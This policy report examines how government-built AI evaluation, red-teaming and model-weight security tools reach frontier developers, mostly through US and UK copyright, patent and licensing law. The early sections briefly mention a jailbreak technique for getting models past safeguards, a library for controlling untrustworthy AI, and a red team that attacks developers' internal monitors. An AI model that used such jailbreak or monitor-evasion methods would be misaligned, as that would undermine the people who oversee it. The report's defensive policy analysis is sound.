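# Getting government-developed AI safety and security tools into industry use

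## What governments have built and how a tool leaves government

Technology transfer means moving something made with public money into use outside government. Federal laboratories in the United States have done it for decades with patents, instruments and software. Since 2023, a few governments have also begun making tools for the handful of companies that train the most capable AI models, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. Officials want these companies to test their models for dangerous abilities, attack them before hostile outsiders do, and stop thieves and spies from copying them. The United States has the best-documented transfer law and record, and Britain is the main example of a government that writes evaluation software and gives it away.

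### Three kinds of tool

Evaluation software gives an AI model the tester's questions or tasks, records the replies, and scores them numerically, often using a second AI model as the judge. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) released one such tool, a software library called Inspect, in May 2024 for anyone from start-ups to other governments to use, according to the UK government's *AI Safety Institute releases new AI safety evaluations platform* (2024).

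CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, examined 23 red-teaming and evaluation tools and found two main designs. Benchmark-style tools come with fixed questions and a fixed idea of who the attacker is, so they are quick to run but hard to adapt. They suit almost anyone, but they cannot cover new attacks until somebody updates them, and CSET found that many existing tools have no active developer. Harnesses, of which Inspect is CSET's model example, provide the framework for running tests but require testers to bring their own data and write their own code, which suits large developers with engineers to spare.

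Red-teaming means deliberately attacking or misusing a system to find its weaknesses before others do. Governments have both red-teaming methods and expertise to pass on. In February 2026, for example, AISI introduced Boundary Point Jailbreaking, an automated technique for generating universal jailbreaks (inputs that get a model past its safeguards on many different requests) against the best-defended systems. Expertise is harder to pass on. To judge whether a chatbot's answer would help someone build a nuclear weapon, a tester needs to know a lot about how such weapons work, and much of that knowledge is secret. One way around this is to build the expertise into software, as Anthropic and the US National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) did with a classifier that sorts harmful nuclear conversations from harmless ones.

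Protective tools guard the model against attack or theft. Some are general security software, as useful to a bank as to an AI company. For example, the AI Cyber Challenge, a US government competition, produced programs that find and repair flaws in code without human help. It is harder to protect the model's weights, the numbers that training produces and that make up the finished model. Anyone who copies them can run the model elsewhere, possibly without the developer's safeguards. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) found no confirmed, publicly documented theft of weights as of December 2025, but warned that security varies across the industry and may not hold against sophisticated attackers.

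Governments have so far produced mainly guidance on protecting model weights. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the US Department of Commerce, is adapting its general catalogue of security controls to AI in a series of "overlays". NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS* lists model weights among the assets to protect. NIST issued a concept paper in August 2025. By October 2026 it had produced an annotated outline for only one of the five proposed overlays, which covers predictive AI, and had not yet released the overlay for AI developers.

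The most demanding specification, Security Level 5, is meant to withstand the most capable state attackers. It grew out of work at RAND, a research organisation, and a task force inside a non-profit is writing the standard, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*. Hardware is further off, because a tamper-proof module for holding model weights still has to be designed and built. In *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) reported that experts from industry, government and civil society ranked this task eighth among the field's most important.

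Governments do offer help in person. A presidential memorandum of June 2026 directs the National Security Agency (NSA) to form security partnerships with willing companies. Horizon's *Who's doing what on AI security in the US government?* suggests that this could include joint red-team exercises, help with vetting staff and hardening data centres. Secret programmes may also produce tools, though outsiders may never see them. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *March briefings set for top-secret program blending cyber security and artificial intelligence* (2026) described one such programme, Bordeaux, which combines cyber security with AI models and hardware. In Congress, Obernolte and Trahan's draft *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* would have a federal AI centre develop and publish "physical and cybersecurity tools" for people who maintain the systems used to train models.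 The proposal suggests that they thought too few such tools were being released.

### The producers

AISI writes the most software for outside use. Since Inspect, it has released ControlArena, a library for experiments on controlling untrustworthy AI systems, and tools for reading AI agents' long records and deciding when a test has run long enough. In June 2026 it added an "Engineering Playbook" and parts of the internal software it uses for its own evaluations. Its staff also work directly with Anthropic and OpenAI on model security through voluntary collaborations, and one of its red teams attacks the monitors that frontier companies use internally.

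The nearest American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) at NIST, formerly the US AI Safety Institute. In September 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to replace the term "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence", and CAISI is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists its duties as developing guidelines, helping industry with voluntary standards, signing voluntary agreements with developers and leading unclassified evaluations of risks such as cyberattacks and chemical weapons. The list does not include writing software for developers, and the recent output NIST records for the centre is mostly guidance and assessments of particular models.

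Funding may explain part of the difference. CAISI receives $10 million a year, about one-eighth of AISI's budget, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story from November. The same story reported that the centre had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research. The centre later released a draft for comment, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), on 24 November. The rest of NIST contributes standards and measurement. In July 2026 the institute also announced an AI Technology Evaluation, which *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (Kelley, 2026) described as grading models on exclusive data.

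The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) and its counterpart for the intelligence agencies, IARPA, mostly fund research done by others. DARPA ran the AI Cyber Challenge, and in June 2026 it announced AI Forge, a programme with the National Science Foundation to make AI more reliable, understandable and secure for national security work. IARPA (2026) launched five AI-focused efforts in April. Its customers are intelligence agencies, so a commercial developer would benefit only incidentally. Both agencies run programmes for a fixed period, and when one ends, any tool it produced needs a new owner or new funding.

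The Department of Energy has 17 national laboratories, most of them owned by the government but run by a company or university under contract. Several have some of the world's most powerful supercomputers. Three (Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia) belong to the NNSA's weapons programme and have classified facilities and deep knowledge of chemical, biological and nuclear threats. In November 2024, ten of the 17 joined the NSA and other agencies in a taskforce on AI testing to develop new evaluation methods and run joint red-teaming exercises, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce*.

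The NSA is newer to testing commercial models. In August 2026, its deputy director said, "We want access to all the models" (Defense One, *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*, 2026).

### From prototype to upkeep

Suppose analysts at a national laboratory worry that AI models could help an intruder take over a power grid's controls, and they want developers to check for this risk. The tool they build for that check would go through roughly these steps.

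1. The analysts establish the need: no existing test covers power-grid controls well.
2. A small team builds a prototype that works on the laboratory's own machines. It may depend on sensitive data, an unusual network or what one researcher happens to know.
3. The laboratory settles who owns the result and how much of it outsiders may see. Employees, contractors and a university may all have contributed.
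4. The laboratory releases the tool to everyone or licenses it to particular firms.
5. Engineers turn the prototype into a product that runs at a company's scale, with its models and under its access rules.
6. The developer adopts the tool, so that its staff run it as a matter of course.
7. Somebody keeps it up, which means fixing faults, following changes in how models work and replacing questions that models have since learned to answer from their training data.

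Problems can start at any of these points, but turning a prototype into a product is awkward because it can easily end up with no one responsible for it. The laboratory's research money may have run out, and the company has not yet decided that it wants the tool. Upkeep also matters more for these tools than for, say, a patented alloy, because developers replace their models within months, while the alloy's properties don't change.

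A government tool can reach industry in four ways. Under a patent licence, the owner of an invention keeps ownership but lets a company use or sell it, sometimes exclusively. With open release, an agency publishes the tool so that anyone may use and change it. In joint development, an agency and a company build the tool together, in the United States often under a cooperative research and development agreement (CRADA). In government-run testing, officials keep the tool and run it on the company's model, which suits secret material such as the classified cyber benchmark in Executive Order 14409.

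### What counts as adoption

Adoption means that a developer regularly uses a tool in its own work. A company has adopted a test if its staff routinely run it on new models and somebody would notice if it broke. Agencies can usually get other figures more easily, but those figures don't measure adoption.

Download counts can overstate or understate industry use of a tool. Automated systems can download the same package thousands of times, and students download it for courses. But a company can copy it once to an internal server and use it daily for years without adding to the count. A signed licence shows that a firm has permission to use the tool, but the firm may never build anything with it.

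Announced agreements need the same care. In May 2026 CAISI made new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. ExecutiveGov reported that the centre had by then completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models, and that developers had often supplied versions with reduced safeguards for testing. Few outsiders get such substantial access. But the figure counts work by government evaluators, and doesn't show whether any of the companies runs a CAISI test on its own or has changed a model because of what the evaluators found.

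Better evidence would be a developer naming the tool in its published test results, company engineers contributing fixes to its code, or continued use after government funding ends. An agency cannot find most of this evidence in its own records. The definition also does not fit government-run testing well, because the developer never receives the tool. The closest equivalent is a company regularly submitting its models for testing and fixing the problems testers find.

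### Who pays and who benefits

Even a good, free tool has an incentive problem. The developer spends staff time and computing on it and accepts delays, while most of the benefit goes to other people, who are spared an attack or an accident.

To take invented figures, suppose a test costs a developer $3 million a year to run, saves it $1 million in trouble, and spares everyone else $20 million in expected harm. Running the test leaves society as a whole $18 million better off but the developer $2 million worse off. Giving the software away changes little, because the $3 million goes on people and computers, not a licence fee.

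Gekker and colleagues make this argument about security against hostile states. They write that each further layer of protection costs much more than the last, while benefits such as lower national-security risk spread across society. They also note that even where fixes exist, cost and integration work can delay or prevent adoption. Some of the authors work for Irregular, a firm that sells security testing to AI developers and governments, and they disclose that their recommendations could enlarge its market. But their point about incentives follows from ordinary economics and does not depend on their word. Just as factories pollute too much because others bear the harm, developers invest too little in safety because much of the benefit goes to others.

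The gap is wider for some tools than for others. Developers have their own reasons to guard against ordinary criminals, because stolen weights hurt the company that paid to train them. Gekker and colleagues estimate that private investment could protect an AI company against moderately sophisticated attackers in about a year, and against highly sophisticated ones in two to three. They think government support is essential only for the top level, defence against states with billion-dollar budgets, which they expect to take at least five years. Evaluation software can also be worth adopting if it saves engineers from writing their own. A company gains much less from a test that can only give it a reason to delay a launch, particularly if a rival skips the test.

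Public funders know this, and it shapes what they fund. DARPA's *AI Forge* (2026) justifies the program on the grounds that many of the AI problems most important for national security lack immediate commercial applications, so private industry does not concentrate on them. That is a sound reason to spend public money on a tool, but it also means there may be no company waiting for the tool when it is ready.

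## Who owns a government-built tool and what the law allows

Suppose the power-grid test now works in the laboratory, and an AI developer asks for a copy. Copyright and patent rights may matter. Copyright covers the code as written and lets the owner stop others from copying, changing or distributing it. A patent covers a method, so its owner can also stop a rival who writes entirely new code that works the same way. Copyright arises as soon as somebody writes the code, while a patent requires an application, an examination and fees.

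In the United States, who holds these rights depends mainly on who employed the programmers. Most of the rules come from two laws passed in 1980. The Stevenson-Wydler Act made technology transfer part of the job of federal laboratories, and a 1986 amendment allowed government-operated laboratories to sign CRADAs. The Bayh-Dole Act lets universities, non-profits and companies keep the patents on inventions they make with federal money. It also governs how agencies license government-owned patents. Congress wrote both laws with inventions in mind, and neither changed the copyright rules for software.

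The rights to the same test would usually fall like this:

| Who wrote the test | US copyright | Patent | Who can license it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federal employees, for example at NIST | Nobody | The government | The agency, but only the patent |
| A contractor-operated laboratory, for example Lawrence Livermore | The contractor, if the department agrees | Usually the contractor | The contractor |
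| A university or company on a grant or contract | Usually the university or company | The university or company, if it chooses to keep it | The university or company |
| An agency and a company under a CRADA | The company, for its own contribution | Each side for its own inventions | Each side, but the company has first call on the agency's inventions |

### Code written by federal employees

If NIST's own staff write the test as part of their job, it has no US copyright. Under section 105 of the copyright law, in the U.S. Code's *Subject matter of copyright*, protection "is not available for any work of the United States Government". Such a work is anything a government officer or employee prepares as part of official duties, so the rule covers the manual and the test questions as well as the code.

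Because the agency has no copyright in the test, anyone who has a copy may run it, rewrite it or sell it. The agency therefore cannot offer one firm exclusive use of the code in return for turning it into a product, or use copyright to make users credit the source or publish their improvements. In GAO's *Technology Transfer* (1988), a report by Congress's audit office, officials described a company that took federal software, made minor enhancements and sold it without paying the agency anything. Government researchers quoted in NIST's *Return on Investment Initiative for Unleashing American Innovation* (2019) complained that outsiders sometimes claim copyright in such software and that the government ends up buying back its own work.

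Section 105 does not require an agency to publish anything, so a classified test can stay secret. The government can still own a copyright that someone else transfers to it, for instance when a contractor writes the code and signs over the rights. The ban on copyright in government works applies only inside the United States, so the government may claim copyright in the same program abroad. A developer with engineers in London, such as Google DeepMind, would therefore want the agency to say what terms apply there.

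Agencies can also impose conditions by contract. GAO's *Copyright Law Constrains Commercialization of Some Federal Software* (1990) described two government distribution centres that did. One sold about 5 percent of its software under an agreement not to copy or resell it, and the other, NASA's, leased 18 of its roughly 1,200 programs on restrictive terms. But a contract generally binds only the customer who signs it. If that customer leaks the program, the agency can pursue the customer but will struggle to stop other people from using their copies.

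In Britain, by contrast, the Crown owns the copyright in code that civil servants write as part of their job, under the Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988. AISI is part of a government department, so it could release Inspect under the MIT licence, a short standard text that lets anyone use, change and sell the software. Users must keep the copyright notice and licence text with any copies, and they accept the software without a warranty. Even these light conditions depend on the government owning the copyright, which would also have let it choose a stricter licence or give one firm exclusive rights. American officials told GAO in 1990 that no other major developed country barred copyright in its national government's works as extensively as the United States did.

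The difference matters little in practice, because developers can build on either country's code without paying. NIST set out both sides of a narrower legal question, whether an agency without a copyright can properly use an open-source licence. The case against is that such licences are copyright permissions. The case for is that their main purpose is to keep code free for others to reuse, and federal code is already free.

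### Contractor-operated laboratories

The programmers at Lawrence Livermore work for the laboratory's contractor, so section 105 does not apply to their work. The contractor can hold the copyright in the grid test and license it, including exclusively. In July 1986, Livermore gave Control Data Corporation, a computer company, an exclusive licence to another program. GAO reported that Control Data was debugging and simplifying the software, adapting it for commercial uses, writing manuals and helping users. In return for the licence, Control Data would pay royalties and give the government access to the improved versions.

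The contractor's freedom to claim copyright depends on the Department of Energy. Under a 1988 policy, a laboratory had to ask the department to release each program before claiming copyright. Two years later, GAO found that the department had received only about ten requests. Lawyers for four laboratories said their contractors had declined to adopt the policy because they thought its drawbacks outweighed its benefits.

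Contractor-operated federal laboratories earn more from software licences than government-operated ones, though still not much. *Prospective Economic Impacts of Allowing Government-Operated Federal Laboratories to Assert Copyright Protection* (Leech and Scott, 2021) reports a survey for NIST covering 2015 to 2019. The contractor-operated laboratories that replied earned about $83,000 a year each from software licences, which would not pay one engineer's salary, and the government-operated ones earned $2,645. The two groups also differ in ways other than copyright, so copyright may not explain the whole gap.

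The contractor usually keeps patent rights too, but the weapons laboratories gained this freedom later. In 1988 Sandia and Livermore still had to ask the Department of Energy to waive its rights to most of their inventions, partly because officials feared that commercial licensing might reveal sensitive nuclear information. The same concern applies to licensing an AI test built on weapons knowledge.

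### Grantees and contractors

Tools developed in DARPA and IARPA programmes usually belong to the university or company that did the research. Under the Bayh-Dole Act, that organisation can keep the patent and license it, while the government keeps certain rights, including the right to use the invention.

Congress deliberately let each funding agency decide who holds the copyright in software its contractors develop, and agencies made different choices. Under the rules GAO described in 1990, a Defense Department contractor could generally claim copyright in its software. But if the government had paid for all of the development, the department usually took "unlimited" rights, which in effect allowed it to make the software generally available. Civilian agencies usually required contractors to ask permission before claiming copyright, but gave blanket permission for some university research.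 Once one of these contractors had the copyright, the government could use the program but could not distribute it to the public.

Agencies have revised these clauses since, but whether an agency can publish a tool it funded still depends on the terms of the award. Two universities could write similar evaluation tools with similar public funding, and only one of the funding agencies might be able to publish its tool. An agency that wants an open tool should therefore require open release in the grant or contract before the work begins.

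Bayh-Dole also includes a safeguard called march-in rights, for cases where the owner of a publicly funded patent fails to put it to good use. The agency that paid for the research can require the owner, or its exclusive licensee, to license somebody else on reasonable terms. If they refuse, the agency can grant the licence itself. GAO's *Intellectual Property* (2026) lists four possible grounds:

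- The owner has not taken effective steps to bring the invention into practical use, and is not expected to within a reasonable time.
- The owner or its licensees are not reasonably meeting a health or safety need.
- They are not meeting requirements for public use in federal regulations.
- An exclusive licensee has broken its promise to manufacture in the United States, or nobody obtained or waived that promise.

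No agency has used this power. Agencies have received about a dozen petitions to use it, most of them about the price of drugs or other medical technologies, and have turned them all down. In December 2023 NIST published draft guidance that would let agencies consider a product's price. It drew 51,762 comments, about 91 percent of them in favour. Two years later NIST had no timetable for finishing the guidance because the agencies involved had not reached consensus.

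March-in would be a poor remedy for AI tools even where the safety ground seems to apply. Suppose a university patents a way to detect tampering with model weights and licenses it to one developer, which refuses to share it. The march-in process is arduous, and the tool could be obsolete before it ended. March-in also applies only to patents, so even a successful agency could not make the university hand over its copyrighted code. Some of the people GAO interviewed valued the power anyway, because the threat of using it gives agencies leverage.

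### Joint work under a CRADA

Under the CRADA statute, 15 U.S.C. 3710a, the laboratory and the company may each contribute staff, services, equipment, facilities and intellectual property, but only the company may contribute money. For the grid test, a laboratory might supply engineers who understand grid controls and a safe replica to attack, while an AI developer might supply its model and computing time and pay part of the cost.

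The laboratory must offer the company the option of an exclusive licence, within a field of use agreed in advance, to any invention that laboratory employees make under the agreement. It may also assign such an invention to the company outright, according to *Patents, Trade Secrets, Digital Products, and Federal Laboratories*, a chapter in a study by the National Academies, which advise the US government on science. The government keeps a free licence for its own use. Laboratories must also give preference to businesses located in the United States that agree to manufacture there.

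An AI developer may care more about secrecy. Testing an unreleased model could reveal its weaknesses, and a rival might request the results under the Freedom of Information Act. In 1988, officials at seven of the ten laboratories in GAO's study said that the risk of such disclosures discouraged companies from working with them. Several proposed letting laboratories treat joint results as trade secrets for up to five years, which the law now allows. Trade secrets that the company brings to the project are protected separately, with no five-year limit.

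NIST (2020) asked Congress to raise the five-year limit to twelve years, mainly for products such as drugs that take a long time to reach the market. Five years should be enough for most AI work because developers replace their models quickly. But the protection for joint results is optional, so a company should get the laboratory to promise it in the agreement.

Copyright is more complicated, because the federal employees' part of the program still has none, while the company owns the copyright in whatever it adds. That works well enough if the parts are separate, but it didn't work for Gossym-COMAX, a program that advised cotton farmers on when to irrigate and fertilise. Researchers from the Department of Agriculture and two universities developed it over more than ten years. They were unsure whether anyone could copyright the result, so at first they distributed it only through Mississippi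 State University's extension service. Some other states resisted the program because they associated it with Mississippi. According to GAO, the universities registered the copyright in February 1989, with the department's support, on the grounds that nobody could identify a distinct federal portion any more.

Agencies also read the law differently. Commerce Department lawyers thought the Stevenson-Wydler Act lets agencies license copyrights, while Defense Department lawyers disagreed. NIST pointed out that no agency has authority under the Act to settle such questions with government-wide regulations. A developer negotiating with two agencies may therefore get different answers.

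### Patents and exclusive licences

Since a government-operated laboratory has no copyright in its employees' code, a patent is its main way to offer a company exclusivity. But US courts don't allow patents on abstract ideas, including mathematical formulas, and they have struggled to say when a program is more than an abstract idea.

The National Academies traced the main Supreme Court cases on software patents. In 1972 the Court rejected a patent on converting one form of binary number into another. In 1981 it allowed one on a process for curing rubber, in which a computer used a known equation to control the temperature. In *Alice* (2014) it rejected patents on a computerised escrow service, holding that an abstract idea does not become patentable just because someone runs it on an ordinary computer. Software can still be patented, and by one industry count software patents made up more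 than 60 percent of new US patents in 2019, though researchers disagree about what counts as software.

Much of the grid test would probably be ineligible for a patent under this rule. Putting questions to a model and averaging the scores looks a lot like an abstract idea run on an ordinary computer, and the questions are data, which usually do not qualify. A new way for a chip to detect that someone is copying model weights from its memory would have a better chance, because it improves how a machine works. The patent office also publishes the details of an invention when it grants the patent, which defeats the purpose of a secret test, and it does not issue patents on classified inventions.

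The Departments of Energy and Defense and NASA together obtained at least several hundred software patents a year from the 1990s, according to the National Academies. But those figures end in 2014, the year the Supreme Court decided *Alice*, and some laboratory representatives say few laboratories now seek software patents.

If the government does get a patent, anyone who wants a licence must first give the agency a plan for developing or marketing the invention. An exclusive licence must also meet five conditions in section 209 of the U.S. Code's *Title 35*:

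1. Exclusivity must be "a reasonable and necessary incentive" to attract the investment that would bring the invention into practical use, or to promote its use in some other way. This would be hard to show for a test that developers could start running tomorrow. It would be easier for a prototype that a firm must spend millions turning into a product.
2. The agency must find that the licence will serve the public, judging by the applicant's intentions, plans and ability. The exclusivity must also go no further than the incentive requires. For example, the agency might give one firm the exclusive right to sell the method to power companies but leave AI developers free to use it.
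3. The applicant must commit itself to bringing the invention into practical use within a reasonable time. It can ask for more time if a refusal would be unreasonable.
4. The licence must not tend to reduce competition substantially or lead to a breach of antitrust law. An agency would have to think hard about this before giving one AI developer a security method that its rivals also need.
5. If a foreign patent or application covers the invention, the licence must enhance the interests of the government or US industry in foreign commerce.

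The agency must announce its plan to grant the licence at least 15 days beforehand and consider any comments. Inventions made under a CRADA are exempt from this notice, which helps companies that don't want rivals to know what they are working on. The 15 days are a small part of the time that licensing takes. Small businesses get first preference if they are at least as likely as other applicants to bring the invention into use.

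Agencies normally grant licences to use or sell an invention in the United States only to firms that agree to manufacture the resulting products substantially there. This rule applies to non-exclusive licences too. It is easier to apply to physical products than to software, but even manufacturers told NIST they were unsure what "substantially" meant. The rule could matter a great deal for the tamper-proof hardware that would protect model weights, because foreign factories make many of the most advanced chips. The word "normally" gives agencies some room to make exceptions.

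Every licence also lets the agency end it, in whole or in part, on any of four grounds: the licensee has failed to bring the invention into use and can't show that it has taken, or soon will take, effective steps to do so; it has broken its manufacturing promise; it isn't meeting public-use requirements that the government issued after granting the licence; or a court has found that it violated antitrust law in carrying out the agreement. The agency can require regular reports on how the licensee is using the invention, but the law keeps them confidential, so outsiders can't use them to find out whether anyone has adopted a tool.

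The five conditions in section 209(a) apply to government-operated laboratories. The National Academies note that the section does not apply to contractor-operated ones, so Livermore, which is contractor-operated, could license its own invention exclusively without meeting them.

### The dispute over software copyright

Federal officials have complained about section 105 for almost forty years. In GAO's 1988 study, which interviewed no businesses, officials at seven of ten large laboratories said that rules on software held back technology transfer. Four of the seven were government-operated laboratories that wanted section 105 changed. The other three were contractor-operated laboratories, which section 105 does not cover, and they objected to the Department of Energy's policy of distributing software publicly. Later debate often wrongly treats all seven complaints as criticism of copyright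 law. NIST's predecessor, the National Bureau of Standards, saw no problem for its own work, because it passed on know-how rather than programs.

The officials argued that laboratory code often needs debugging, manuals and customer support before anyone else can use it, and that a company that pays for this work may find a competitor selling the same federal code more cheaply. The U.S. Department of Commerce (1988) made the same argument to Congress that year, adding that foreign competitors got the software free.

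GAO returned to the question in 1990 and found more support. Senior officials at six of seven agencies said the rule significantly constrained them, although they could not measure how much. Officials at four agencies estimated that at least 10 percent of their software had commercial potential. The National Institutes of Health had signed about 130 CRADAs but was still negotiating its first with a major software component.

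Some of the evidence suggested that copyright wasn't the only factor in whether companies took up government software. The Army Corps of Engineers worked under the same copyright law, yet software was the subject of 9 of the 26 CRADAs it had signed or was negotiating. The Corps could also share the cost of some projects, which may have mattered as much to its partners as copyright. A small company turned down federal software that helped dermatologists choose treatments. It cited the lack of copyright as one reason, but it also thought dermatologists weren't ready to use the software.

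In its 2019 green paper, NIST reported that, "according to stakeholders", the ban constrained commercialisation, and acknowledged that several commenters opposed changing it. The following year NIST drafted an amendment to give agencies what it called a "limited copyright". The new section 105(d) would have covered computer programs that came out of research, development or engineering at a federal laboratory. To get protection, the laboratory would have had to apply to register each program within six months of the employee disclosing it, and obtain a registration certificate. Employees could have received up to $150,000 a year in royalties, or more with the president's approval. The White House budget office cleared the proposal, and NIST sent it to Congress as one of ten changes to technology transfer law.

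In *Copyright and Software Created by Federal Labs*, a presentation to a National Academies committee, the law professor Michael Carroll argued that the change was unnecessary. He said that federal code is a public resource, and that a company that improves it already owns the copyright in its improvements and can make money from them if they are valuable. In his view, a company that won't invest without exclusive rights to the public's code as well is asking for a transfer of wealth from the public to itself. He also thought that if employees lacked a reason to prepare their software for the market, agencies should address that through the employees' duties.

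Carroll dismissed GAO's 1990 report as outdated and said it failed to account for companies' copyright in their own additions. The first criticism is fair, since the software business has changed enormously. The second is not quite right, because GAO did discuss those additions. It reported Control Data's worry that a rival could undercut it by taking the same federal code and making minimal changes. Carroll replies that if a rival can catch up so easily, the improvements probably weren't significant.

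Some laboratory researchers also feared that licensing would distract them from basic research and make it harder to swap code with university colleagues. The Department of Energy's patent counsel warned GAO in 1988 that companies usually sell programs without the source code that people need to change them. Missing source code is a serious drawback for an AI safety test, because a developer's engineers need to see how the test produces a score before they can trust it or adapt it to a new model.

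Carroll conceded one use for copyright, which is that it would let a laboratory choose a "copyleft" licence. Such a licence requires anyone who distributes an improved version to share the improvements on the same terms. An agency might well want this for a safety tool, but American agencies lack the legal power to require it. The British government has that power but chose not to use it for Inspect, which it released under the MIT licence.

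Leech and Scott made the main attempt to estimate the proposal's costs and benefits. They forecast that lifting the ban would bring agencies $86 million a year in licence revenue and cost them $295 million, though they considered the cost figure too high. They also forecast up to $4.3 billion a year in wider economic benefits, but this estimate is weak. They multiplied one year's growth in the US economy ($847.5 billion) by the share of growth they credited to software (15 percent), and then by federal agencies' share of software employment (3.4 percent). The calculation doesn't measure the effect of copyright, so the result would be the same with or without the ban.

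The forecast also relied on only 23 survey respondents. NIST's *Software Copyright Impact Survey*, the plan for the survey, had proposed inviting about 400 technology transfer managers and expected half of them to answer. It noted that people in the field generally favoured the change. The respondents also expected the share of software released into the public domain to fall by 30 percent, and Leech and Scott accepted that this might make some existing users less productive.

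In 2021, a National Academies committee thought that laboratories should give away much of what they produce, but that government ownership might sometimes serve the public better by helping a product reach the market. That seems about right for AI tools. A test that every developer ought to run gains little from copyright, while a security product that needs years of private investment might gain more, if exclusivity does raise adoption.

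Congress has not adopted NIST's proposal. It has amended section 105 three times since 2020, most recently in December 2025, but the section still has no exception for laboratory software. The exception in the current U.S. Code's *Title 17* lets faculty at certain government institutions, such as Air University and the National Intelligence University, own the copyright in works they write for scholarly publishers. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Defense Civilian Faculty Copyright Act of 2025* (2025), a bill introduced in December 2025, would amend section 105 again, but it also covers only works by faculty.

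## How patent licensing from federal laboratories works and where it stalls

Suppose a researcher at a federal laboratory invents a way for a chip to detect that someone is copying model weights from its memory. If the laboratory patents the method, AI developers will need a licence to use it. The laboratory's technology transfer office, which handles patents and agreements with companies, is responsible for arranging that licence.

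GAO's *Federal Research* (2018) examined each step of this process at the Departments of Defense and Energy, NASA and the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which together accounted for nearly 90 percent of federal research spending. The auditors held 38 interviews with officials and 22 with outsiders, and reviewed 222 licences that took effect in fiscal year 2014. Half of the outside interviews were with organisations that help laboratories find partners, and only three were with companies or industry representatives, so the audit contains little from firms that tried to license something and gave up.

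An earlier survey found many of the same problems. The IDA Science and Technology Policy Institute, which does research for the government, interviewed transfer staff at 26 laboratories, including NIST, Livermore, Los Alamos and Sandia, between September 2010 and February 2011. It also spoke to 13 agency offices and 33 other people and organisations in the field. The survey relied mainly on the transfer offices, so most of its evidence about researchers and companies is second-hand.

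### Getting researchers to report inventions

The process starts when the researcher files an invention disclosure, which describes the invention to the transfer office. Without one, the laboratory may never consider whether the invention has a use outside the laboratory. Officials at all four agencies told GAO that some researchers lack the training to recognise a patentable invention. Navy officials said the process intimidates researchers, and others said researchers are too busy. NIST officials added that some don't file because they think the cost of a patent application will come out of their research budget.

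Royalties are a weak incentive for federal inventors. In 1992 GAO urged 21 agencies to pay inventors all of the first $1,000 or so that their inventions earned each year, and only four (NASA and the three military departments) already did. Under a flat 15 percent share, an invention that earned $2,000 would bring its inventor $300. The law now guarantees inventors the first $2,000 each year and at least 15 percent of the rest, but most inventions earn too little for this to change anyone's behaviour. NIST's inventors shared about $31,000 in 2024.

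Laboratories could reward disclosure in other ways. The Stevenson-Wydler Act requires them to count technology transfer in performance reviews, but most of the transfer staff IDA interviewed either didn't know whether their laboratory did so or said it didn't take the requirement seriously. Livermore was an exception, treating a patent as equal to a publication. Some laboratories also make researchers charge every hour to a project, which leaves no time for transfer work unless a project pays for it.

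Late disclosure to the transfer office is a particular risk in AI, where researchers often put their results online immediately. A government-operated laboratory must apply for a US patent within a year of the first publication or lose the right to one. If the chip researcher posts a paper and tells the transfer office 13 months later, anyone can use the method. That may be fine if the laboratory wants every developer to have it, but the laboratory should make that choice deliberately.

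After disclosure, the office has to track the invention, and some offices do this badly. Navy officials described their system to GAO as "plagued by outages". The Army's network security staff shut down the Army's patent database in 2015 because it did not meet security requirements, and officials didn't know whether every laboratory had copied its records into spreadsheets. NASA had a central system that other agencies wanted to learn from. One outside interviewee said three or four laboratories under different agencies can work on the same subject with little contact. That could easily happen with AI testing, which NIST, the NSA and the Energy Department's laboratories all do.

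### Deciding what to patent

The office next decides whether the invention is worth a patent, often with a committee and a patent attorney. An application takes about two years on average to be granted or abandoned. To keep a patent in force, the owner must then pay fees, which in 2018 were $1,600 after three and a half years, $3,600 after seven and a half and $7,400 after eleven and a half. Federal agencies pay the same rate as large corporations, while universities usually get a discount. The total of $12,600 is small for one important invention but adds up over hundreds of speculative ones.

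Agencies therefore limit how many patents they keep. NIH officials said that tight budgets and fees led them to keep fewer, and NASA lets patents lapse if they don't attract a licensee. NASA also lists thousands of its expired patents in a public database so that companies can use the inventions freely. AI tools will often be obsolete before the later fees are due, but enforcing a patent can also cost millions of dollars, according to Energy Department officials. A patent that its owner can't afford to enforce gives a licensee little protection.

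Laboratories also differ in how much priority they give to patenting. Department of Energy officials told GAO that the nuclear security laboratories focus on technology for the weapons programme rather than patenting. Those laboratories have some of the knowledge AI developers most need for testing. In 2009, GAO had already called for clearer technology transfer priorities at the department's laboratories.

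A laboratory's director can greatly affect how much it patents and licenses. One transfer official told IDA that patents and licences had dropped drastically, largely because the director did not support them. Another said a new director wanted the laboratory to focus solely on science. IDA also cites a 2000 study by Jaffe that attributed a decline in patenting in the mid-1990s to congressional criticism of how laboratories handled conflicts of interest and fair access for companies.

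### Finding a company

Few federal inventions attract several companies seeking a licence. Even NASA, which NIST officials considered one of the best agencies at promoting its inventions, told GAO that it was not choosing between several applicants. Many inventions are at an early stage, so a company has to spend heavily before it knows whether they will work as products. One outside interviewee said that NASA officials may overestimate how finished their technology is, and so underestimate the time and the millions of dollars a company will need.

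Some companies never hear about the inventions. Organisations that broker deals told IDA that industry was largely unaware of the laboratories, and one described having to ring several people at several laboratories to find the right contact. Transfer offices often lack the staff to look for customers. IDA roughly estimated that NIST had 8 transfer staff for 2,881 researchers, or one for every 360. Oak Ridge, a contractor-operated laboratory, had one for every 116, and an Army weapons research centre had one for every 720. Three-quarters of the laboratories and agencies said a shortage of funding held them back.

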